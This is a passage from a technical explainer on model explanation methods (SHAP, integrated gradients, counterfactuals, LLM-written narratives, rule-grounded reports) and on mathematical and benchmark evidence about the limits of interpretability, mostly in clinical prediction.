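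Exact calculation is impractical for models with many inputs. A model with eCARTv5's 97 inputs has about 1.6 × 10²⁹ groups of inputs to evaluate. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to avoid evaluating every group. For other models, Kernel SHAP fits a sum to a sample of altered copies, much as LIME does, but chooses weights that make the sum exact for both the baseline and the patient. In our example, this fixes the starting value at 10 and the total credit at 60. The best fit to the two remaining cases then gives credits of 35 and 25 again.

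### What counts as absent

A Shapley calculation needs an output for a patient whose lactate is "absent", and most models cannot run with arbitrary gaps in the record. The layer must put something in the gap, and that choice can change the explanation more than the choice of method does. Here are our patient's Shapley values against four different comparison patients:

| Comparison patient | Lactate | Blood pressure | Total |
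|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Low blood pressure only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| High lactate only | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Both signs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 21.25 | 16.25 | 37.5 |

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that averaging over many comparison patients in this way correctly computes the version of SHAP that fills gaps with values drawn from a reference group. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the average risk is 32.5%, and our patient's risk is 37.5 points above it. As with the boosting machine's curves, a screen that shows "lactate: +21" should also show what the patient is being compared with.

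Drawing the replacement values from other patients can create records that no real patient could have. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe models that predict death in hospital for intensive-care patients with acute heart failure. Their 18 inputs include both the lowest and the highest anion gap, a measure of acid build-up in the blood, from the first 24 hours. If a layer keeps a patient's lowest value of 18 and takes a highest value of 14 from someone else, the model receives a record whose minimum exceeds its maximum. The model will return a risk, but its training data contained no such records, so the test fails the validity condition from the first section. LIME has the same problem with photographs, because it greys out patches and the model may not have been trained on photographs with grey patches.

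One remedy is to fill gaps only with values that plausibly accompany the patient's other values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, but the usual approximations assume that inputs are independent, which brings back the impossible patients. The remedy can also assign importance to inputs that the model does not use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a mortality model that did not use body mass index. The index still received high importance because it correlates with inputs that the model did use, such as arm circumference and systolic blood pressure. Knowing a patient's body mass index helps predict arm circumference, and therefore the model's output.

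Researchers disagree about which fault is worse. According to the taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues reject the correlated version because it confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues, writing about risk management, object to judging a model on points that real data never reach. Crediting an unused input seems the worse fault when explaining what drove an output, since changing that input would not change the output. But a layer that avoids this fault may be describing how the model handles unrealistic inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that the different versions give such different results that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning. They recommend that anyone presenting Shapley values state which version they calculated.

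### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one input changes slightly. Gradients suit neural networks, whose training already uses them. The bar chart for the simulated aircraft in the first section similarly shows how sensitive the score is to each input at the current values.

If *L* and *B* in the intensive-care formula could take any value between 0 and 1, our patient's gradient would be 20 + 30 = 50 for lactate and 10 + 30 = 40 for blood pressure. These equal the effects of removing each sign because the formula is a straight line in each sign separately. Real models curve, so the gradient and the effect of removing a sign can differ. If a model's risk climbs steeply as lactate goes from 2 to 4 and is flat above that, the gradient is zero for a patient with a lactate of 8, although the risk would be far lower with a lactate of 1. Madsen and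 colleagues note more generally that such methods often measure local sensitivity, which need not match the effect of a change that matters to people.

For an image, a saliency map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. It shows where small changes would affect the output, but not which property of those pixels matters. A bright patch over the lower left lung could mean the model responds to fluid, to a tube a surgeon has already inserted, or to the contrast of the image.

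Integrated gradients, the method that Steerling-8B uses to rank words, looks beyond the immediate surroundings. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a general formula, which for a single baseline *b* becomes

attribution of input *j* = (*xⱼ* − *bⱼ*) × average gradient for *j* on the straight line from *b* to *x*

As the input moves from neither sign to both, the gradient for lactate rises from 20 to 50 and averages 35, while the gradient for blood pressure rises from 10 to 40 and averages 25. In this example, the method gives the same numbers as the Shapley calculation, and they can be misread in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for both methods, and the next section covers their theorems.

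The formula gives no credit to a pixel that has the same value as the baseline, because the first factor is then zero. A black image is a common baseline. A collapsed lung shows up on an X-ray as a dark area, so with this baseline its darkest pixels would get almost no credit, even if the model had based its diagnosis on them.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the recommendation. For our patient, it could read, "With normal blood pressure and the same lactate, the risk would have been 30% and the system would have advised staying on the ward." This is the only explanation so far that takes the threshold into account, so it explains the advice and not just the score. If the threshold were 25%, the explanation would have to cite lactate instead, since normal lactate would reduce the risk to 20%.

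Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations for people affected by automated decisions, such as applicants for loans. They argued that stand-in models like LIME's trade off accuracy, simplicity and the range of cases they cover, in ways that are hard to convey to a lay person. A counterfactual requires no understanding of the model. To find one, a computer looks for the altered record *x*′ that minimises

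*λ* × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises outputs far from the target *y*′, and the second penalises records far from the original *x*. The search raises *λ* until the output is close enough to the target.

The distance *d* determines which explanation a person receives. At the 40% threshold, either normal lactate or normal blood pressure alone would have kept our patient on the ward. Suppose the lactate is 5 and would have to fall to 2, while the systolic pressure is 85 and would have to rise to 90. In raw units, lactate is closer because it needs a change of 3 rather than 5. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by how much the input typically varies between people. If the typical variation is 0.5 for lactate and 10 for blood pressure, the distances become 6 and 0.5, so the patient receives the explanation based on blood pressure.

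A careless search can return people who could not exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 or 1 and left the distances unscaled, it returned earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose real averages were 3.7 and 2.7. Scaling the distances brought the grades back into a sensible range. For images, the closest input with a different label is often a copy with changes people can barely see, so it doesn't give them a useful explanation.

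The corrected search also changed the race of every Black student in the published examples, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But when a counterfactual leaves an input unchanged, that is not evidence that the input was irrelevant. The sentence about our patient's blood pressure, for example, does not rule out that lactate was decisive. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals. Like the formula, each counterfactual describes the model, not the effect of a treatment.

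### Language models that turn numbers into prose

Because many people find SHAP values hard to use, developers have begun using language models to turn them into short narratives. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists six systems that do this. In the typical process, which Van den Bulck and colleagues followed, software calculates the SHAP values and puts the largest ones into a prompt, together with the person's data and some background. The language model never examines the opaque model, so at best its text is faithful to the SHAP values it was given and has the same gaps.

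Van den Bulck and colleagues tested how well five language models reproduced such tables for 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, employment and education. Every model stated at least 90% of the input values correctly on every dataset. The direction of an input's effect was harder to get right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct 98.6% of the time, but GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, was correct only 71.2% of the time.

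Most of the errors sounded reasonable. In 86% of the cases where the text got the direction of an input's effect wrong, it presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini said it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with commitment. The prompt sometimes made invention more likely. For a third of the students, all three inputs in the prompt favoured passing, so none of them explained why the model had predicted failure. Two of the language models explained the prediction by presenting strengths as risks. One told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

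These errors are dangerous because they match what readers expect. The two most expensive models in the test made far fewer of them, and newer models may do better still. Developers can also check the text automatically. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each input's value, direction and rank from the narrative. The system then compares these with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction.

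Such a check cannot catch claims that have no counterpart in the table. The heart-failure system that Chandrasekaran and colleagues built gives its language model SHAP values, clinical notes and medical background, and the prompt forbids any mention of SHAP or the model's internal workings. A sample narrative attributes the patient's low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs and recommends closer monitoring of the kidneys. The narrative may be medically sound, but the SHAP values contain no such diagnosis, and a doctor reading it cannot tell which parts describe the prediction model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues admit that the language model added outside information despite explicit rules against it. A smaller language model sometimes reported that patients were receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when they were not.

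Another language model graded the narratives against plain SHAP text on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall, the narratives scored 0.807 and the SHAP text 0.558. But their faithfulness scores were almost identical, at 0.761 and 0.753. Nearly all of the gain came from plausibility, usefulness and how well the text helped a reader make sense of the case. No clinicians took part in the grading. The result suggests that narration improves the presentation of an explanation but does little for its accuracy.

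### Text tied to recorded rules

A stricter approach is to have something other than a language model make the inference. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) proposes that experts first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. A language model would read the case and propose values for the variables, and it would have to re-examine the case if those values were inconsistent. The network would then make the inference, and a language model would put the recorded steps into words. The proposal is untested, and Leonelli regards translation between ordinary language and the network's variables as an unsolved problem.

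*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) presents a working system with a similar aim. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026) describes an earlier program that compares a patient's record with encoded medical knowledge and scores the match with dengue fever, malaria and influenza. The new system leaves those scores unchanged. It applies fixed rules to them and to the patient's data, and records the premises, rule, conclusion and reason at each step.

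For example, the engine can recommend a dengue antigen test only if the result is missing from the patient's record and a clinician-reviewed policy lists the test for that gap. It also distinguishes findings that were never measured from those that were measured but do not support the diagnosis. In one patient's dengue report, a low white cell count was checked for and did not support the diagnosis, so the report treats it as observed evidence and the antigen result as missing.

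The engine chooses the recommended actions using the rules shown in the record, so in that respect it is closer to an interpretable model than to the other layers described here. For the disease scores, it only reports what the earlier program calculated.

Das and colleagues audited the engine's records for 11,289 patients, each compared with all three diseases. All 203,202 numbers they checked matched the earlier program's output. The labels for observed and missing evidence were consistent in 99.29% of 1.7 million entries, and the 12,117 conflicts came from five recurring patterns in the exported files. In a smaller test on 90 records from 30 patients, a checking program accepted all intact records and caught all 450 deliberate faults, such as false patient facts and tests outside the policy.

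They also tested what happens if the engine does not distinguish incomplete evidence from missing evidence. The recommendations changed in 20 of the 90 records. In ten dengue records, the engine no longer detected a warning sign for which it had only partial data, and it recommended fluids and rest instead of an urgent review. The disease scores were the same in both versions, so an explanation of the scores alone would not have shown the change.

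The audit shows that a reviewer can trace a recommendation to recorded data and a policy entry, but not that the recommendation is good for the patient. The clinicians reviewed only the policy, and nobody measured diagnoses, doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes. If the data wrongly marked a dengue test as done, for example, the engine could fail to recommend a test the patient needed, and its record of the reasoning would still pass these checks. The traceability also has gaps, since the records keep at most eight findings for some steps, and Das and colleagues did not show that every sentence in a report corresponds to a recorded step. Fixed software generates the current reports, and a language model whose output is limited to what the rules permit is still only planned.

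## What mathematics says about the limits of explanations

Every explanation layer leaves something out. SHAP's two numbers for our patient don't show that 30 of the points depend on both signs being present, and a counterfactual describes only one of many possible changes. Rudin argues that better methods cannot fix this, because explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong". Later authors have proved narrower results about what users can learn from particular kinds of explanation. Some of these results also affect interpretable models.

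### Rudin's argument, step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. A separate explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation and throw the opaque model away.
2. The user cannot tell where the two differ.
3. The user therefore cannot trust the explanation of any particular case.
4. A user who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the model either.

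Rudin gives the example of a stand-in model that agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time. One explanation in ten is then wrong, and the user doesn't know which. She prefers to call these approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

Step 1 holds for an explanation meant to reproduce the model's output for every possible patient. A counterfactual isn't meant to do this, and it can be free of errors because it covers so little.

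Step 2 is only partly true. A hospital that runs the opaque model can run the stand-in on the same patients and compare the outputs to find the 10% on whom the two models disagree. The more serious problem is that this comparison can't show whether the models agree for the same reasons on the other 90%. Rudin's example of a stand-in that predicts rearrest from race shows that they may not.

The last step assumes that the explanation is the user's only reason to trust the model. A doctor might also trust a model because it did well in a trial.

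### The reply from idealisation

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin by pointing out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists routinely use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions. For example, a physicist calculating how long a steel ball takes to fall from a table ignores air resistance because the error is too small to matter. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies this idea to explanation layers, arguing that an explanation can give people an adequate understanding of a model without matching all of its outputs or computing them in a similar way. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, argues more generally that departures from the truth often help people explain things, and puts the burden of proof on those who insist on truth.

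According to the reply, explanations differ from the model, but not every difference makes them untrustworthy. This is convincing when the user has a definite question and the distortion does not affect the answer. In those cases, step 3 does not follow from step 2, but the reply does not refute step 2 itself. The physicist knows that air resistance cannot be ignored for a feather. A doctor looking at a chart of SHAP values usually has no such knowledge of the explanation's limits, and can easily mistake the amount of the prediction attributed to an input for the effect of changing that input.

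Defenders of the reply seem aware of this. *Idealization and Explainable AI* limits the claim that explanation models serve as idealisations to cases "when things go well", and Sullivan wants to distinguish idealisations from deceptive explanations.

### What a perfect explanation would leave open

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) consider what a scientist could conclude about the world from an explanation layer that made no errors. Scientists check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism of the disease being modeled, so even perfect results on both would not show that the disease works the way the model does.

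One of their cases is a 2021 study in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained neural networks to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right. The maps were faithful in this respect, since swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. The maps highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of lung, so people needed to know something about X-rays to see that the markers were irrelevant.

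A false clue is harder to detect when it holds in all the available data. Suppose sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones in every hospital researchers can reach. A model that detects the position and a model that detects the disease would make identical predictions on data from those hospitals, so more testing of the same kind could not tell them apart. A sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the two models, but researchers would have to create or find that case deliberately, by altering an image or finding a ward where staff position everyone the same way. Either way, they would need to know something about the disease or the clue that they could not learn from the model or its explanation.

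Oh and Jin argue that a model could be right about every possible patient and still reach its answers by steps that have no counterpart in the body. They conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses, which people must then test against other evidence. They don't object to relying on such a model's predictions.

The paper's argument is about opaque models, but it does not depend on the explanation being approximate, so it applies equally to an interpretable model, whose explanation is exact. The paper also considers building known causes into a model's structure. A faithful explanation could then describe real causes, but only because the builders put that knowledge in.

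### When an attribution cannot answer the question

Most users of a recommendation system want to know something simple, such as whether a slightly higher lactate level would raise or lower a patient's predicted risk. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a large family of feature attribution methods cannot guarantee a correct answer to even a question like this.

Let Φⱼ(*f*, *μ*, *x*) be the number that a method gives to input *j* for model *f* and patient *x*, where *μ* is the group of comparison patients. The theorem covers methods that have two properties. A method is complete if its numbers always add up to the gap between this patient's output and the average output for the comparison group:

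Σⱼ Φⱼ(*f*, *μ*, *x*) = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)], with *X* drawn from *μ*

It is linear if, whenever the model is a plain sum of one-input functions, each input gets the number it would get if its own function were the whole model:

if *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *fₚ*(*xₚ*), then Φⱼ(*f*, *μ*, *x*) = Φ(*fⱼ*, *μⱼ*, *xⱼ*)

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

Three hypothetical models that use only lactate illustrate the problem. The patient has a lactate of 4, and the comparison patient has 1.

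| Model | Risk at 1 (comparison) | Risk at 3.5 | Risk at 4 (patient) | Risk at 4.5 | Attribution to lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 35% | 40% | 45% | +30 |
| B | 10% | 45% | 40% | 35% | +30 |
| C | 38% | 35% | 40% | 45% | +2 |

When a model has only one input, completeness alone requires the attribution to equal the patient's risk minus the comparison patient's risk. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, although a higher lactate raises the risk in A and lowers it in B. Models A and C behave identically around this patient but get very different attributions.

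Adding inputs doesn't help, because linearity ensures that if the output depends only on lactate, lactate gets the same attribution as in a one-input model. Someone can then keep the model's behaviour unchanged for inputs close to the patient's and adjust its output for distant inputs until lactate's attribution takes any desired value.

The proof requires a flexible class of models. For any behaviour in an interval around the patient's value, the class must include every model that behaves that way inside the interval and continues outside it as two joined linear pieces. Common neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The comparison group must include some values outside the interval. If the user knows the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and attributions correctly show the effect of a change.

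"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the risk rises or falls as lactate increases. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of answering "falls" across all the models in which the risk falls. Its specificity is its lowest chance of answering "rises" across all those in which the risk rises. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every such rule

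specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. Always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based on the attribution has a better guarantee than these.

This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't mean that people who read SHAP values are wrong half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case and proved that, for a simple family of randomly drawn curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict how the output would respond to input changes. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

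People do draw the inferences that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule "had no effect" on the measured survival benefit, but a value of zero does not guarantee this.

### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question exactly and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. To find out whether normal blood pressure would have kept our patient on the ward, the hospital can change that value and run the model once.

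Questions about a range of values take more runs. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output ever moves by *ε* or more as one input moves by up to *δ*, and knows that the output cannot change faster than *L* per unit of input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that *n* runs at randomly chosen values can give

specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

The test never gives a false positive, and it misses fewer real effects as *n* grows. With *L* = 1, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially if several inputs can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray would take roughly 20,000 runs.

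This is also the best answer to step 2 of Rudin's argument. A user who can query the model can check a specific claim about it by submitting an altered record, provided that record is similar to the ones the model was trained on. If the owner keeps the model secret and won't allow queries, step 2 holds in full.

### Why rankings change when a model is retrained

Many reports on a model rank its inputs from most to least important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are interchangeable, no such ranking can have three properties that users would like:

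- It is faithful: it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable: it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete: it decides every pair, with no ties.

Consider haemoglobin and haematocrit, two blood measures that nearly always rise and fall together. Let *H* and *C* equal 1 when haemoglobin and haematocrit, respectively, are low. Two training runs on the same data might produce these models:

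- Model D: risk = 10 + 8*H* + 2*C*
- Model E: risk = 10 + 2*H* + 8*C*

Both models give 20% when both measures are low and 10% when neither is, so they are equally accurate on almost all patients. Such models belong to the Rashomon set, the many models that fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

The proof is short. A complete ranking must put one of the two measures first. If that is haemoglobin, a stable ranking must keep it first for model E. But model E gives haematocrit more weight, so the ranking is not faithful to E. If haematocrit comes first instead, the ranking is not faithful to D.

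Under this strict definition of "faithful", the contradiction arises without completeness, because a ranking faithful to D must put haemoglobin first and one faithful to E must put haematocrit first. The trade-off among three properties appears only if "faithful" means that a ranking never contradicts the model. A tie between the two measures would then count as faithful, because it doesn't claim that either matters more. Caraker and colleagues use this looser meaning when they recommend ties. Under both definitions, the ranking only has to follow the attributions, which may themselves fail to predict the effect of changing an input.

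The word "complete" can also mislead, because Bilodeau and colleagues use it to mean that the attributions add up to the right total, while Caraker and colleagues use it to mean that the ranking has no ties. If SHAP gave two inputs 30 points each out of 60, the explanation would be complete in the first sense but not in the second. Caraker and colleagues also wrongly describe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both, and the theorem is about what such methods fail to reveal.

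### How often this happens

The proof matters in practice only if training produces models like D and E. Caraker and colleagues argue that it will whenever training involves chance and treats two correlated, equally useful inputs alike, since each is then equally likely to be ranked higher. High correlation alone is not enough. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because one input was clearly more important.

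To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least 3 of the 20 models ranked the importance of some pair of correlated inputs in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more. The survey did not include eCARTv5, a boosted-tree model whose 97 inputs would put it in the second group.

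The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of inputs, even one near the bottom of a ranking, although the paper's introduction describes it as the share in which the most important input changes. Most of the datasets came from a benchmark collection. Six of the nine "healthcare-related" datasets were unstable, but one of the nine was about software defects. Twenty models are too few to detect every unstable pair, so the true share by this definition may be higher.

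The problem also affects explanation methods other than SHAP and models other than boosted trees. In the breast cancer data, 41% of input pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under a method that measures importance by shuffling each input's values. In a separate comparison, neural networks had far more unstable pairs than boosted trees.

Explanations of individual cases can change too. In a simulation of loan applications with five closely related measures of income, for 43% of the rejected applicants, at least one of 25 equally valid models would have given a different main reason. The explanation of a patient's case could change the same way after a hospital retrains its model on new data. If the hospital never retrains, the ranking stays the same, but the order of interchangeable inputs is still arbitrary.

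### Averaging many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models with different seeds, averaging each input's importance across them, and reporting a tie when the data cannot distinguish the importance of two inputs. A hospital that does this keeps using its original model and changes only the explanation. In simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced flips in the importance ranking of correlated inputs from 16–19% to 3–4%.

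Some pairs need many more models. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, the flip rate was 45% with single models and still 30% with averages of 25. It fell to zero with averages of 50, but this probably means little because the study had only 50 models, and therefore only one such average.

A larger difficulty is that the average describes the models that training tends to produce, but the patient's advice came from only one of them. The average of models D and E gives each blood measure 5 points. If the hospital uses model D and the laboratory wrongly reports a low haematocrit, the error changes the risk by 2 points, not 5. Caraker and colleagues accept that people debugging a model in use need that model's own values, with a warning that they are unstable. The same seems right for anyone explaining a particular recommendation. The average is more useful for telling a hospital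 or a researcher which inputs matter in general.

### The choice behind an interpretable model

An interpretable model's calculation can be described exactly, but the choice of that model may still be arbitrary. If the hospital uses model D, "8 points for low haemoglobin and 2 for low haematocrit" describes the calculation exactly but doesn't explain why the hospital uses D rather than E. The only reason may be the random seed.

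The choice between models D and E makes no difference for most patients. But a patient with low haemoglobin and normal haematocrit has a risk of 18% under D and 12% under E. If the hospital acts at 15%, it will act on this patient's risk under D but not under E, even though the models are equally accurate, and someone who reads only D will not learn this.

The models that are easiest to read can be the most arbitrary in how they divide credit between interchangeable inputs. Caraker and colleagues calculate the ratio of the credit received by one of two such inputs to that received by the other under different training methods. For random forests, which average many independent trees, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. For boosted trees, it is 1/(1 − *ρ*²) in theory, where *ρ* is the correlation between the inputs. At a correlation of 0.9, this formula gives 5.3, but they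 measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5. For the lasso, the ratio is infinite.

The lasso trains a linear model with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which keeps the model short by setting many of them to exactly zero. The infinite ratio follows from assuming that the lasso keeps one input from each correlated group and drops the rest. This is a simplification, since a lasso can keep both of two moderately correlated inputs. Caraker and colleagues did not test the result on data. The assumption is more realistic for near-duplicates such as our two blood measures. Scoring systems and rule lists that penalise every extra input or rule also tend to keep only one of two near-duplicates, so haematocrit may still be medically relevant even if a scoring system gives it no points.

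The problem remains even when CORELS proves that a rule list is the best possible, because a list that uses the other measure may misclassify only a handful more training cases.

Builders can choose between the inputs deliberately. Caraker and colleagues note that their result does not apply if the training method has a built-in preference between the inputs. For example, a hospital could decide to use whichever blood measure its laboratory reports sooner. It could also remove the duplicate before training, at the risk of losing some useful information. Builders of opaque models can do the same, but with a short scoring system a doctor can see which measure they chose and ask why.

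## What benchmarks show about the accuracy cost of interpretability

Rudin argues that with well-prepared structured data (tables whose columns mean something to people), there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complicated models and much simpler ones. Many people assume that a model has to give up accuracy to become interpretable. DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated this idea in a funding call with a chart in which models become less accurate as they become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart isn't based on any data and that its axes have no units.

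She adds that interpretability can raise accuracy. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records for cables dating back to the 1890s, and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance significantly by interpreting the results, correcting problems in the data and discovering false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models they found used a small number of meaningful inputs.

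This is Rudin's own account of a project she worked on, and it supports a claim about how people build models. A team could also train an opaque model on the repaired data, so the gains may come more from the repair than from the form of the final model. A readable model helps people notice that data need repair, but an after-the-fact explanation can sometimes do the same, as when LIME showed that a classifier relied on message headers. Benchmarks test only whether readable models predict as well as opaque ones when both use the same fixed data.

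### Boosting machines against boosted trees

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) reports the most direct recent test, which covers 40 yes-or-no prediction tasks. It uses 24 real datasets, on subjects such as health, credit and marketing, and 16 artificial ones built to contain difficult combinations of inputs. Every model used the same data splits, and Krishnamoorthy tuned the settings without using the test cases.

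The opaque models were LightGBM and XGBoost, two standard programs for boosted trees, the type of model eCARTv5 uses. The readable models included the explainable boosting machine, RuleFit (which extracts if-then rules from many trees and adds up their weights) and two versions of Krishnamoorthy's own method, IAIML. The table shows results for the better version of IAIML. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

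| Model | AUC, 24 real datasets | AUC, all 40 | Average number of parts, all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.9080 | 0.9188 | 3,273 table cells |
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 0.9174 | 3,415 leaves |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 0.9168 | 1,708 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 0.9118 | 131 rules and terms |
| IAIML | 0.9002 | 0.9105 | 122 patterns and terms |

On the real datasets, the boosting machine scored 0.0014 below LightGBM, which means it correctly ordered 14 fewer pairs of cases out of every 10,000. Its overall lead comes from the artificial datasets, so that lead should count for less. The result is more believable because Krishnamoorthy was promoting a different method and had no reason to favor the boosting machine.

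The smaller models lost slightly more, with RuleFit trailing LightGBM by 0.0091 on the real datasets. The gap was wider on F1, which combines the share of cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. LightGBM scored 0.780, the boosting machine 0.768 and RuleFit 0.730. A different alarm threshold might have narrowed this gap, but the scores show that two models can rank cases almost equally well and still differ more in their yes-or-no predictions.

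On three small medical datasets, with 155, 303 and 768 patients, the better version of IAIML beat every other model by 0.005 to 0.010 in AUC. Krishnamoorthy attributes this partly to compact models being less easily misled by chance patterns in small samples. But choosing the better of two versions after seeing the results also adds to IAIML's reported advantage.

### Is a model with thousands of parts still readable?

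Krishnamoorthy's count is meant to approximate how many fitted parts a reviewer would have to inspect to check a whole model. By this count, the average boosting machine is about as large as LightGBM and nearly twice as large as XGBoost. Krishnamoorthy warns that the parts are not equivalent across models and suggests timing people as they use the models to get a better measure.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the boosting machine. The cells for one input lie side by side along a curve, so a reader can take in dozens of them at a glance. The leaves of boosted trees can't be lined up this way because they mix inputs. A single prediction also uses few cells. A boosting machine with 20 curves and 10 surfaces for pairs of inputs calculates one patient's risk from a starting value and 30 cells.

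An auditor can manage thirty numbers, but that is probably too many for a doctor in the middle of a shift. Checking the entire model means studying all 20 curves and 10 surfaces, any of which may have the irregular jumps that Koike describes. A specialist with enough time can examine the boosting machine piece by piece, but can't read it as easily as a four-line rule list. The machine's accuracy also isn't evidence of how accurate a four-line list would be.

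RuleFit is far smaller, with 131 parts, but Krishnamoorthy notes that its rules typically have three or four conditions each, so the model could contain several hundred conditions. On the real datasets, it scored 0.0077 below the boosting machine, which is one estimate of how much performance is lost by going from thousands of parts to roughly a hundred.

### The choice of readable model matters

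Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They ran nine on the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, and seven on the 79 where it was to predict yes or no. Their results show how much accuracy a builder can lose by picking the wrong interpretable model, but not how much is lost by choosing an interpretable model over an opaque one, because they tested no opaque models.

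Boosting machines ranked first at predicting numbers. The second group included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, and the bottom group included plain linear models and single decision trees. For yes-or-no tasks, boosting machines had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple method, did badly, but the others had no consistent order. Billa and colleagues could not reliably predict the best method from properties such as the number of cases or inputs, so a hospital would have to try several.

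Billa and colleagues also changed the mix of outcomes in the test data, for example by increasing the share of positive cases to as much as double. For numerical predictions, the leading methods mostly kept their rankings, while decision trees and a polynomial model dropped. This is a fairly mild test of moving a model to a new hospital, where staff may also measure things differently. The datasets were also cleaner than hospital records, because the researchers deleted every row with a missing value.

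A simple model can nearly match a complex one on one dataset and do far worse on another. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) compared models on seven datasets in *XNNTAB*, using F1 averaged over the classes. On a credit dataset, logistic regression, a standard linear model, scored 0.701 against XGBoost's 0.716. On Covertype, a large forest dataset, it scored only 0.476 against 0.942. A single decision tree reached 0.844 on Covertype, so much of the loss came from using a linear model on nonlinear data.

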